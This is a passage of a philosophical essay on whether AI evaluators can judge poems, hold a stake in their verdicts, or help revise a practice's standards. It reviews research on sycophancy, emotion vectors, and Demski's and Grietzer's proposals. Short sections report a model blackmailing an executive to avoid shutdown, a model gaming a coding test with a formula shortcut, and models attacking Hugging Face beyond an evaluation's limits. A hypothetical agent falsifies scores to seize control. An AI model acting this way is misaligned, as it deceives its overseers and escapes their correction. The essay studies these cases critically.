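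Researchers call a model sycophantic when it gives in to a user without good reason. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, gave in 93.9% of the time when asked whether it was sure. All the models in the study gave in less often when their first answer had been correct, so they weren't giving in entirely at random. But a model that never changed an answer would look ideal on this kind of test.

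More recent work therefore sets two requirements. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires that pressure leave the probabilities of a model's answers unchanged and that a change in the evidence alter them. Taken literally, the second requirement allows a model to switch from one wrong answer to another. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) closes this gap by counting a revision as successful only if the new answer is the one the supplied information supports. It counts a model as stubborn if the model keeps its old answer despite that information.

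Evidence and pressure often favour the same conclusion, so a changed answer may not show which of them caused the change. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by writing four versions of each case: with evidence only, with pressure only, with both and with neither. One of their examples is the claim that a patient should receive antibiotics. Suppose a model gives this claim a probability of 40% with neither, 70% when a test result supports it, 55% when a manager pushes for it without evidence, and 80% with both. The evidence then adds 30 points without the pressure and 25 with it, an average of 27.5. The pressure adds 15 points without the evidence and 10 with it, an average of 12.5.

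A good participant would respond strongly to the evidence and not at all to pressure from a manager. Guo and Cui found that telling models to resist pressure sometimes made them move away from the answer the person wanted. The pressure is still affecting the answer in these cases, though the result can look like independence. They tested only small open-weight models, and many of the differences between models changed with how they asked for an answer.

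In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested frontier models on multiple-choice questions. They added a suggestion that conflicted with the model's answer, and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. Half the suggestions were correct, so adopting one wasn't always a mistake.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
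|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 seems much better than Sonnet 5 at resisting the user's unsupported suggestions, nearly four in five of which Sonnet 5 adopted. But Opus 5 also tended not to change its answer when a trustworthy source corrected a real mistake. The source's credibility made a difference of only 6 points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

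The two tendencies are also hard to separate within a single model. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to be sycophantic, the models also adopted fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). In open-weight models, setting a small set of parameters that supported sycophancy to zero also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections.

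Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to claims in their input, including the user's. A wish to please the user does not seem to explain the results, because the user's false belief had about as much effect when the model was told that only an independent grader would see its answer.

In these experiments, a good reason to revise was usually a reliable source. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes rules for judging how models handle long conversations, accepts that a source's reliability can affect a claim's weight, but does not accept a speaker's standing alone as evidence. The editor's point about line 9 is a different kind of reason, because anyone can check it against the poem. A test closer to her case would give a model one sound objection and one equally confident but irrelevant one, and see whether only the sound one changed its verdict. People would have to agree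 on which objections were sound, but that is often easier than agreeing on how good a poem is.

Some challenges question the speaker's right to make a claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that newer models resisted social pressure that had worked on earlier ones, and answered objections skilfully. But they still gave up basic claims when the researchers argued that models get everything second-hand from their training. That may be a fair criticism of the model, but it is no evidence that the claim is false. An editor told that she merely absorbed her taste from a teacher can reply that line 11 still doesn't scan. A model that withdraws a checkable claim because someone has questioned its standing confuses its standing with the claim's truth, and Fenoglio's argument wouldn't justify the withdrawal even if he is right.

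### Who answers now?

At present people and companies answer for what models do, and which of them should answer depends on what went wrong. Leibo and colleagues explain that with ordinary machines, we usually hold the operator responsible if the machine worked as specified and the manufacturer if it didn't, as when a car's brakes fail. By this reasoning, a magazine that rejects poems on a model's advice owes the poets an explanation. If the developer sold the model as able to read whole poems and it stops after 40 lines, the developer is at fault. A poet who burns her drafts because a chatbot gave them low marks also bears some responsibility for relying on it.

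Schlangen likewise holds that organisations must take responsibility for the commitments of the systems they deploy, because anyone who disagrees with a system's label needs someone to take it up with. Fenoglio applies the same view to systems that act with little supervision. He discusses a July 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was evaluating went beyond the limits of the test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In his view, no accountability passed to the models, since people had set the goal, permissions and limits, and human institutions had to answer for the breach.

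Taking responsibility for a verdict is different from being able to defend it. The magazine's editor can apologise to a poet and reverse the decision. But if the poet asks why the model gave her poem a low score, the editor may have no way of finding out. She can reread the poem and explain what she thinks is wrong with it, but those reasons will be her own, and the model will have saved her no work on that poem.

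Others answer for AI systems today, but that also doesn't show that a system could never answer for itself. An employer often has to pay for an assistant's negligence at work, yet the assistant still answers to her colleagues for her judgements. Similarly, a magazine could remain liable for its model while the editors kept a lasting record of the model's claims and concessions, held its later verdicts to that record, and adjusted their trust in it accordingly. Fenoglio could still call this quality control on a tool, but that description would be harder to defend if the editors also let the model hold them to their own record, and changed a verdict because it had shown that they praised a broken line in one poem and condemned a similar one in another.

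## Must a judge have something at stake?

If the editors trusted a human critic less after a run of careless verdicts, she would probably mind. The magazine's model could lose their trust in the same way, but we have no obvious reason to think that it would mind. Some philosophers conclude from this that it isn't really judging. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A standard binds only those to whom falling short of it matters.
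2. Nothing matters to a learned evaluator.
3. So no standard binds a learned evaluator.

A judge needs a stake in the judging, which means she stands to gain or lose something by how it goes, or cares how it goes.

The word "binds" can mislead here, because a standard can apply to something that doesn't care about it. A speed limit applies to drivers who don't care about it, and a thermometer that reads three degrees too high is wrong even though nothing matters to it. Defenders of the argument can accept both points. They mean that the thermometer is wrong only by our standard and wasn't itself trying to get the temperature right. In their view, the same is true of a model that overrates a weak sonnet.

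### Giving a damn

In a 1979 essay on getting computers to understand English, the philosopher John Haugeland made famous the complaint that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, repeats his story of a woman whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. Any movement might have crushed it, so she "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", variously suggesting that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator can choose the right one only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed, and that understanding embarrassment requires a sense of self that can itself be awkwardly compromised.

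Language models now translate such stories well, so Haugeland's argument fails as a prediction about translation. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) had already identified two gaps in it. He had not shown that a system must simulate this kind of personal involvement to understand it, and a system might simulate the involvement without having it.

Haugeland's defenders can reply that a good translation doesn't prove understanding. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), which applies his essay to language models, argues that understanding requires caring and the capacity to take responsibility, so a machine that lacks them doesn't understand, however well it translates. This protects the thesis from the evidence about translation, but it also makes it hard to see what a machine could do that would count against the thesis.

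Haugeland later gave an example closer to judging. In his interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he explained that scientists put their theories at risk, because only some possible results are compatible with a theory. Someone who didn't care about a conflict between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist. If scientists can't resolve the conflict despite every effort, they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland was confident that computers can't take responsibility in this way. He argued that a person can refuse a rule she has been given, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program.

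Haugeland drew on Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that people cope with new situations because they are practically involved in them, with bodies that move about and things to do. A computer that only processes descriptions of a situation has no such involvement. Some researchers tried to build AI on the ideas of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who inspired this view. Dreyfus (2007) argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that fixing their work would require making it more Heideggerian.

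### Norms that begin with staying alive

Enactivists, who explain minds by the way living things maintain themselves, offer a biological version of the argument. A bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar because sugar is food, and more of it is better for the bacterium, whatever any observer thinks. Unlike a pebble, a bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself and can fail, so some things are good or bad for it.

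Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, argued that an organism must not only rebuild itself but also detect whether its conditions are improving or deteriorating and regulate itself accordingly. He calls this ability adaptivity. Without it, an organism would be either alive or dead, and no condition in between would be better or worse for it. A model that scores poems does nothing to keep itself in existence, so on this account nothing can be good or bad for it.

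García-Valdecasas objects that some non-living processes organise themselves in the way these theories describe. In autocatalysis, for example, the products of a reaction speed up the reaction, but we don't think the reaction has a purpose. He also argues that the theories don't identify who or what benefits when a process keeps itself going. Without a beneficiary, it is unclear why continuing should count as success.

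Even if the need to survive explains why sugar matters to bacteria, it doesn't settle how to judge a poem. That need rules out some ways of living and leaves the rest open, and an editor with terrible taste can survive as well as one with good taste. Enactivists can answer that people developed standards for poetry because things already mattered to them as living creatures. That history is plausible, but to exclude a machine, they would have to show that concern for anything can arise only from concern for one's own survival.

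### What can a judge lose?

A poetry editor can have at least three kinds of stake in her verdicts. Her welfare is at stake if she could lose her job over bad choices. Her reputation and membership are at stake if colleagues might stop asking her opinion. And she may care about the poems, so that turning down a good one would bother her even if nobody found out.

The enactivist argument requires a judge to have a stake in its own survival. Haugeland's story about the rat requires a self that can lose face, so the stake there is closer to reputation. His scientist only needs to care whether the theory is right.

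Human judges can do without some kinds of stake. A football referee should have no interest in who wins, so leagues forbid referees to bet on their matches. Detachment can be a condition of judging well, as Kant thought it was for judging beauty. Someone who holds that a judge needs a stake will answer that a good referee still cares about refereeing well. That is fair, but it means that a stake in the result is not what makes him a judge.

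Caring about reaching the right verdict can be enough of a stake for a judge, even with no money or reputation at risk. A juror who votes by secret ballot in a case that the newspapers ignore can vote carelessly without losing either, yet many jurors in her position take great trouble. If she does too, she must care about getting the verdict right.

A bored expert is a harder case for the defender. Suppose a man who authenticates stamps lost interest years ago in stamps and in whether he is any good at judging them. He keeps working out of habit and is right 99 times in 100. Dealers are sensible to rely on him, and when he passes a forgery he makes a mistake, whether or not he minds. His accuracy doesn't show that he must still care a little, because habit explains it just as well, as it explains why people spell correctly in shopping lists that nobody else will read.

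If forgers switched to a new kind of paper, a stamp expert who did not care about his work would go on passing the forgeries until somebody told him. A colleague who cared might notice something odd and send for samples. Caring seems to matter more for noticing that one's way of judging has stopped working than for judging a particular stamp correctly. It does not guarantee either, since a critic may love poetry, worry about her reviews and still judge poems badly.

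These cases suggest that the first premise is true only in a narrow sense. A judge who holds herself to a standard must, almost by definition, care about meeting it. But the standard can apply to her verdicts, and they can meet it, whether or not she cares.

### Does training give a model something to lose?

The terms "reward" and "loss" don't by themselves show that a model has anything at stake. A reward is a number used to adjust the model's parameters. For example, a language model might write two reviews of a poem, which a reward model scores 0.9 and 0.1. In a common method, the training program subtracts the average, 0.5, which leaves +0.4 and −0.4. It then adjusts the parameters to make the first review more likely and the second less likely, and gives the two adjustments equal weight.

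If changing a model's parameters harmed it, high scores would therefore harm it as much as low ones. The program would make the same adjustments for scores of 100.9 and 100.1 as for 0.9 and 0.1, because it uses only their distance from the average. A hundred extra meals, by contrast, would make an enormous difference to someone who was starving. Nothing in the arithmetic marks a score below which things are going badly for the model.

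Developers also discard models that score poorly, but this doesn't show that the models have something at stake. Cooks abandon recipes, and we don't think the recipes lose anything. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) makes a similar point about simulated creatures that a designer's program weeds out for poor performance. The creatures themselves don't appreciate that this is happening.

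*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model doesn't understand the reward signal as a reason and can't reflect on whether to accept it. A student with a low mark can decide that her teacher misread the essay, whereas the training program changes the model's parameters directly. But people also learn in ways they can't refuse. One bad oyster can put someone off oysters for years. We know that something went badly for that person, because she was ill, but with the model we observe only the change in behaviour. Something may have gone badly for the model too, though the reward isn't evidence of that.

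### Machines that must look after themselves

If training doesn't supply a stake, engineers might try to build one in. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines whose own overriding goal is to preserve themselves. Organisms do this through homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, blood sugar and other internal states within limits compatible with life. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well this is going. According to Science News' account of the proposal, *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense threats to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide it towards survival.

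Man and colleagues later tested a small part of this idea on a network that reads handwritten digits. Its vulnerable internal state is its learning rate, which starts at 0.005 and determines how much each example changes the network's parameters. At regular intervals, the network can "ingest" the digit it is reading. A digit from 5 to 9 raises the rate by 0.0005, and a digit from 0 to 4 lowers it by the same amount. Before changing the rate, the program simulates the network on recent images at the old and new rates, and it makes the change only if the new rate gives more accurate readings.

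The researchers made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every image of a zero might now count as a nine. An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one when there were no swaps, but with a swap after every 100 images it fell almost to chance while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues see this as the advantage of having "skin in the game".

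The result may show only the advantage of an adjustable learning rate. The researchers compared their network with one whose rate was fixed and one whose rate changed at random. They did not include a network that could adjust its rate sensibly without ingesting anything, and they acknowledge that they did not test standard methods such as Adam, which adapts the size of each update. The vulnerability also seems slight. In the paper's pseudocode, the effect depends on how the network classifies the digit. If it misclassifies a 3 as an 8, the program makes the increase for an 8 available, and the network can still reject it.

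The network's supposed stake is also the wrong one for a critic, because the network does well by matching the latest labels, regardless of who changed them or why. Man and colleagues suggest that such systems could help recommendation services keep up with people's moods and fashions, but an editor who cared about poems would sometimes refuse to follow a fashion.

An agent with money and a lasting memory raises the same difficulty. Suppose the magazine's model earned a fee for every accepted poem that subscribers liked, paid for its own servers, and shut down when its account was empty. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) sets three conditions that a single artificial agent of roughly this kind must meet: it must have a continuing body or organisation with its own history, take part in language with others, and be precarious, meaning that what happens affects whether it continues. In the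 paper's comparison of earlier systems, strategic language agents without bodies meet only the language condition, and simulations of self-maintaining systems meet only the other two.

Engineers can inspect whether a system meets such conditions, which is an advantage over asking whether it cares. But meeting the conditions doesn't show whether an empty account would be bad for the model or would only end it, and if the developers kept a backup, it wouldn't even do that. The fee would also train the model to choose what subscribers like, which could easily make it a worse judge of poems.

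### States that work like emotions

Some states inside existing language models affect behaviour in ways that resemble caring. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as desperation, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some cleaning, the result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity whose strength they could measure while the model processed other text. They could also add the pattern to the model's activity, which researchers call steering.

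The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the message was just as cheerful.

To study the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They summarised the answers as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

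The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (0.85).

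So these vectors help cause the model's choices. It is less clear that they do so by making the model like or dislike an activity. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model reads "format data into tables" might instead change how it represents the activity, as if the request came from somebody unpleasant. The choices were also hypothetical, since the model did not go on to do what it had chosen.

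Another experiment bears more directly on standards. The model had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their totals without adding them up. Without steering, the model exploited this in 30% of attempts. It did so every time with the "desperate" vector added, and never with the vector subtracted. One of the programs checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, so it would have given wrong totals for many other lists.

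In an unsteered attempt, the "desperate" vector became more active as the tests kept failing and less active once the trick had worked. If this resembles a stake, it is a stake in passing the tests, like the candy that tempted MacIntyre's young chess player to cheat. A programmer who cared about the program would not have been relieved when the trick worked. The text of the steered attempt showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone who read only the model's explanation would have missed what caused the model's behavior.

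Sofroniew and colleagues do not address whether the model feels anything, and they found no emotional state that persisted through a conversation. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next words. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. If the "desperate" vector is as active for a bankrupt character in a novel as for the assistant, its activity can't by itself show that anything matters to the model. The researchers add that their methods could have missed a lasting state, and that the model can look back at earlier text when it needs to, so persistence may be the wrong thing to look for.

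The second premise, that nothing matters to a learned evaluator, is therefore too simple for a model like this one. Some things do matter to the model if it is enough that an emotion-like state changes what it chooses. The study leaves the question open if things can matter only to a system that can itself be better or worse off.

### Keeping to a standard and having authority

People who say that computers don't give a damn may be worried that a system with nothing at stake has no motivation to keep to a standard once people stop checking. Or they may be worried that its verdicts have no authority, so nobody else has a reason to accept them. Epoché Magazine (2023) draws a conclusion about authority, using Haugeland's remark to argue that we should not trust software with life-and-death decisions.

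Researchers can partly test the worry about motivation by giving a model work with no sign that anyone will check it and seeing whether the quality drops. Other people's care can make up for some of what the system lacks. The stamp expert would be much less of a risk if a colleague who kept up with forgers' methods retrained him every month, and the magazine's editors can reread a sample of poems and retrain their model.

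Authority doesn't generally depend on the judge's motives. Doctors rightly act on a blood test, although nothing matters to the machine that ran it, because they know how accurate the test is and who is responsible for it. An editor who knew the same things about a model's score could treat it as evidence too. Punishment may be different, because a defendant could reasonably want his sentence decided by someone who understands what prison is like, even if a program would have chosen the same sentence. Epoché Magazine's conclusion is most plausible for decisions like this one, but it rests on what we owe the defendant, not on doubts about accuracy.

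A stake can also strengthen a judge's motivation while weakening its authority. Man and colleagues themselves ask what could go wrong with robots built for self-preservation, and suggest also giving them empathy. Sofroniew and colleagues put Claude in a fictional company where it learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive who could stop this was having an affair. When they added the "desperate" vector, Claude resorted to blackmail in 72% of attempts, but it never did when they added the "calm" vector.

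Many countries protect judges' salaries and tenure so that judges don't lose their livelihoods over an unpopular ruling. A model that had to earn subscribers' fees to stay in operation would have no such protection. If it rejected a poem, the poet could fairly ask whether it did so because the poem was weak or because the poem wouldn't make money.

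## Can a learned system help to extend and revise a practice's standards?

A model that judges well by a magazine's present standards may still be no help when those standards need to change. People in a practice sometimes conclude that their past verdicts were wrong. This is the hardest part of a practice for a learned evaluator to share, because it learned from those verdicts.

The reception of Emily Dickinson is a well-documented case of critics revising their standards. When the first selection of her poems appeared in 1890, four years after her death, her editors had changed some of her wording and punctuation and smoothed some of her rhymes. In 1892 the poet Thomas Bailey Aldrich complained in the *Atlantic Monthly* that her verses lacked form. He rewrote one of her stanzas so that it rhymed properly and expected readers to forget her. In 1955 Thomas H. Johnson published an edition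 that restored her dashes and wording, and critics now count half-rhymes like the one Aldrich replaced ("pearl" with "alcohol") among her strengths.

A model trained in 1892 on critics' verdicts would probably have given half-rhymed poems low scores until people changed their minds and supplied new verdicts. To help revise the standard, it would have had to give critics a reason to doubt some of the verdicts it had learned from.

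Such reasons were available, since the novelist William Dean Howells had praised Dickinson in 1891 and critics valued surprise and economy in other poets. A reader could therefore have used some of the period's verdicts to challenge others. But most people who failed to rhyme in 1892 presumably lacked skill, so discarding every old-fashioned verdict would have made a system no more useful than keeping them all.

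The blogger andreiski argues in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* that many tasks people dismiss as subjective do have standards, and that people can revise them. In andreiski's view, these standards rest on how well judgements fit together, not on measurements of the world. If that is right, a critic arguing for half-rhyme would try to bring the verdict on Dickinson into line with verdicts that critics had better reason to trust.

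### Feedback that people can correct

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes the kind of learning this would take. His main example is how children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes and learn to treat them as mistakes. Nobody can give them a complete set of rules, and the rules teachers give have exceptions. Even a fluent speaker can be wrong about whether a sentence is correct. Yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly from these imperfect sources. Demski wants a machine that could learn norms in this way, without having to treat any kind of feedback as final.

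That includes feedback about how to interpret feedback. In Dickinson's case, a system might receive corrections at several levels:

| What the feedback is about | Example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A poem | This half-rhymed poem is weak. | The critic may have missed what the half-rhyme does. |
| Verdicts on poems | Ignore rejections that mention only the rhyme. | Some of those poems were weak, and the rhyme was just the easiest fault to name. |
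| Ways of choosing which verdicts to ignore | Ignore a complaint if the same critics overlooked that fault in famous poets. | The famous poets may have used the fault to better effect. |

Someone could question the rule in the last row too, so the levels have no natural end. Demski responds by having a single learner work at all of them, so that what it learns at one level carries over to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful for judging both poems and critics.

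Standard statistical methods can do part of the work of revising a practice's standards, because they treat a critic's verdict as evidence that later evidence can outweigh. Suppose a system starts with even odds that a certain poem is good. A critic rejects it, and the system counts the rejection as evidence of four to one against, which lowers the probability to 20%. Three other readers then praise the poem independently, and the system counts each as evidence of two to one in favour. The odds are now eight to four, so the probability rises to 67%.

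Suppose the system learns that this critic rejected every half-rhymed poem on principle. His rejection is then no evidence about this poem, and the system should stop counting it, which raises the probability to 89%. It should also go back and discount his other rejections of half-rhymed poems, but still trust him on poems with full rhymes. Demski calls feedback that a system can treat this way "reinterpretable". He also wants old labels to remain useful when categories change. If critics stop regarding half-rhyme as failed rhyme, the label "doesn't rhyme" still contains information about how a poem sounds.

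People must also be able to correct how the system reaches its verdicts, even when the verdicts are right. The editors might agree that a poem is weak but object that the system marked it down because the poet was unknown. A separate component could receive such objections and adjust the rest of the system, but then nobody could correct how that component worked. Demski therefore wants people to be able to give feedback on every part of the system that can change its behaviour.

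### Does the correcting have to stop somewhere?

Demski sketched a design to show that these demands were not simply impossible. It uses quantilisers, programs that optimise only mildly to limit the damage from a faulty score. Suppose the magazine wants a proposal for new guidelines. A quantiliser needs a fairly safe source of proposals, such as a model of what human editors would suggest, and a way to score them. It picks at random from, say, the top tenth of proposals instead of taking the one with the highest score. If one in 10,000 proposals from the source would ruin the magazine, the chance of picking a ruinous one is at most ten times as high, or one in 1,000, however bad the scoring is.

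In Demski's design, other quantilisers choose the scoring method, the source of proposals and the size of the top group. Further quantilisers choose the inputs to those, and so on. Each output contains everything needed for another round, so repeating one process can replace the endless hierarchy. The aim is to reach a state that another round would not change.

Demski himself identifies two serious problems. First, the system has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in its beliefs, and because this translation is fixed, it could not later reinterpret what its trainers had told it. Dickinson's case requires exactly that kind of reinterpretation. Second, people may be unable to correct a bad starting point. Harmful initial programs could select successors that look harmless but have subtle faults, and then disappear from the process. A magazine would have similar trouble if its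 founders hired only people who shared a certain prejudice and then retired.

The second version in Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* is built from systems that answer questions, including what makes a good question-answering system. This is meant to let the design improve how it interprets feedback. But it still relies on people to give good feedback about very abstract matters, where they can easily overlook things they would notice at once in a particular poem.

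A published review by a researcher who signs as Jérémy, approved by his colleagues Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects to the language example. Journalism and fiction require different treatment of facts, and readers of different genres tolerate different things, so language has no single correct usage. On this view, a system that used language better than people would be better at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, rather than closer to one ideal. Poetry has no single ideal either, since a good ballad and a good haiku have little in common.

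Jérémy also complains that Demski leaves "process" and "feedback" undefined, and he is not satisfied by any of Demski's ways of handling the endless levels. Learning what people really mean by their feedback only restates the problem, because any evidence about what they mean can also be wrong. A single learner for all levels would need shared principles, and something would have to correct how it applied them. A system that examines itself depends heavily on its initial assumptions, so two such systems might never agree. The reviewers accept that a research agenda need not have solved these problems.

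Lasting disagreement over standards would be less worrying in poetry than in cases where a system has power over people who never accepted its initial assumptions. Two poetry magazines could revise their standards honestly for fifty years and end up far apart, and readers might be glad of the choice.

Demski's follow-up post *Normativity* (2020) argues that human values, in the normative sense, have no ground truth. There is only a process of revision that can change any particular belief, including beliefs about what makes a revision legitimate. A commenter, Bunthut, replied that such a process still needs a formal system with fixed assumptions, and that only physics would limit a system that could revise everything. Demski answered that he wants something closer to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware places few restrictions on the programs it can run. He also thinks that teaching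 can stop once the machine's uncertainty about values is close enough to our own. His reply is reasonable, but it does not solve the problem of the starting point, because a fixed part may do harm long before anyone recognises it as the cause.

### Good work that leads to more good work

A system that can revise its standards also needs some way to recognise an improvement. In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Grietzer answers this by drawing on MacIntyre's account of practices. He argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics, art or friendship, instead of directing their actions at final goals. In these practices, excellent actions tend to bring about more excellent actions. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person makes the world kinder by kind means.

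Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities of good mathematics, such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems, and observes that an achievement may have some without others. But work that is good in one way tends to lead to further work that is good in other ways. The best results are part of a larger unfolding story and give a sense of being "on to something". Tao therefore tentatively suggests that the separate qualities are aspects of one general notion of good mathematics.

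Grietzer argues that when we revise our values, we should treat a value's connections with other good things as evidence that it picks out something real. Suppose mathematicians find that work with this larger significance reliably leads to clearer proofs and stronger theorems. For Grietzer, this is evidence that they were right to value the significance for its own sake. Someone looking for a short list of final goals might instead conclude that it matters only as a means to proofs and theorems.

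This suggests how a model might argue for a change of standard without simply counting old verdicts. It could point out that poets who gave up full rhyme were writing poems that critics admired for other reasons. But bad standards spread too, as when the poems that ended with a bird led to more poems with the same ending. Grietzer acknowledges that some kinds of "anti-excellence" promote themselves, and he treats the tendency to produce more good work as only part of what makes work good. Somebody still has to judge whether the later poems are good. The evidence may also come late. Dickinson published only about ten poems in her lifetime, so few poets could have built on her work while she was alive.

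Grietzer also proposes a decision rule for an agent that values some quality x. The agent scores each possible action a by adding two amounts:

U(a) = f(how x the action is) + g(how much x to expect from the agent's later actions if it does a)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. For example, suppose a model is sorting submissions for the magazine, x is fairness in judging, f can go up to 10, and g can go up to 3.

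| Action | Fairness now (at most 10) | Later fairness (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every poem with full care | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Judge slightly less carefully and use the time to study past mistakes | 8 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Falsify scores to gain control of the magazine | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agent takes time to study its mistakes because this reduces fairness slightly now and increases it more later. It does not falsify scores, because g can never make up for a present loss of more than 3 points, however much future fairness is at stake. An agent that only maximised total fairness over time would falsify the scores if it expected to judge fairly for long enough afterwards.

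Under this rule, a model whose analysis favoured half-rhyme would have to make the case in honest reviews, rather than quietly raise the scores of half-rhymed poems until the editors' taste changed. Grietzer compares this to the difference between scientists who submit papers, which have to survive other people's judgement, and scientists who spread what they believe to be true through fraud, threats or bribery. He thinks that the practice as a whole is a better guide to its own future than any one member's theory, and that people can influence it safely only if their ideas face this kind of judgement.

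He gives several reasons to think that AI systems could learn to act in this way. When good actions create opportunities for more good actions, success reinforces the habit that produced it. An agent that pursues a distant goal by any means has to guard against its own methods. For instance, if a government sets up a secret police to protect democracy, the police may come to distort its efforts.

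Grietzer also lists conditions under which training might succeed. The reward model would have to rate x well enough for good habits to carry over to new cases. Good actions would have to build up resources for further good actions, as when an actor earns better parts by acting well in a regional theatre, rather than by first gaining political power and using it to get parts. The agent would have to be able to gain useful skills without losing x. Finally, the trained model would have to be usable as the basis for a new reward model that human experts judge to be closer to what they mean by x than the old one.

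If the last condition held repeatedly, the system would be helping to refine a standard. But the essay reports no experiments, so someone would have to test these conditions. Each new reward model could also have faults that the next agent learns to exploit, as happens in over-optimisation, and the experts would have to notice this.

### Would a practice's boundaries hold for an AI?

The decision rule protects the magazine only if the agent rates falsifying scores as very unfair, or restricts itself to actions that count as judging poems. Grietzer thinks practices plausibly have natural boundaries, but he doesn't find them easy to draw. He asks whether a mathematician is practising mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question applies to an AI mathematician that opens a programming console, searches the web for papers or takes over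 the Earth's resources for computing power.

We can ask the same about a model that judges poems. Surely it may look up a word in a dictionary, and perhaps the poet's earlier books, although some editors prefer to read without names. Writing to the poet under a false identity to find out what line 9 means might well lead to a better-informed judgement, but it would be wrong because it is dishonest. That objection comes from a general standard of honesty, not from the idea of judging poems.

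Grietzer comes to a similar view. Practices depend on supporting activities such as fundraising, coaching and therapy, and he imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that strips the Earth for computing power to serve one couple better. To rule this out, he appeals to virtues such as kindness, honesty and accountability, which apply to everything an agent does. So the agent would need these general virtues as well as the boundaries of a practice like mathematics or poetry, and it is harder to say what kindness requires than whether something is a proof.

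The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been trained with Grietzer's rule, so the attack is not evidence against it. But the attack does suggest that a boundary obvious to people may not restrain a capable system.

Revision adds a further difficulty because practices change their boundaries as well as their other standards. The magazine's editors did this when they admitted prose poems. A system that could revise any standard without anyone's agreement could also revise the limits on its own actions. A human editor can't do this so easily because her colleagues have to accept the change. Requiring a model to get the editors' agreement would restrain it more reliably than its own representation of where poetry ends.

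### Different roles in one practice

Whether models could help change a practice's standards as people do depends on what norms are. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn patterns of what is appropriate in each kind of situation, complete those patterns in new cases, and maintain them through sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes how children pick up many norms without deliberate teaching. People who have adopted a norm often enforce it too, sometimes with just a disapproving look.

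If human norms are learned patterns of this kind, a language model that has learned the same patterns may differ from us mainly in degree. Unlike us, it has learned about disapproving looks only from text.

This account explains well why norms last, but it has more trouble with Dickinson, because many critics in 1892 sided with Aldrich against her. If the norm was just whatever critics enforced, he was largely right, and later critics replaced his standard without correcting it. A defender can answer that critics also enforced norms of argument, such as that a reviewer should ask what a poem is meant to do, and that later critics used these norms against the rule about rhyme. Gillian Hadfield, whose work Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes, also thinks norms result from interactions within groups and change over time. She therefore objects to building values into AI as if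 they were a fixed truth.

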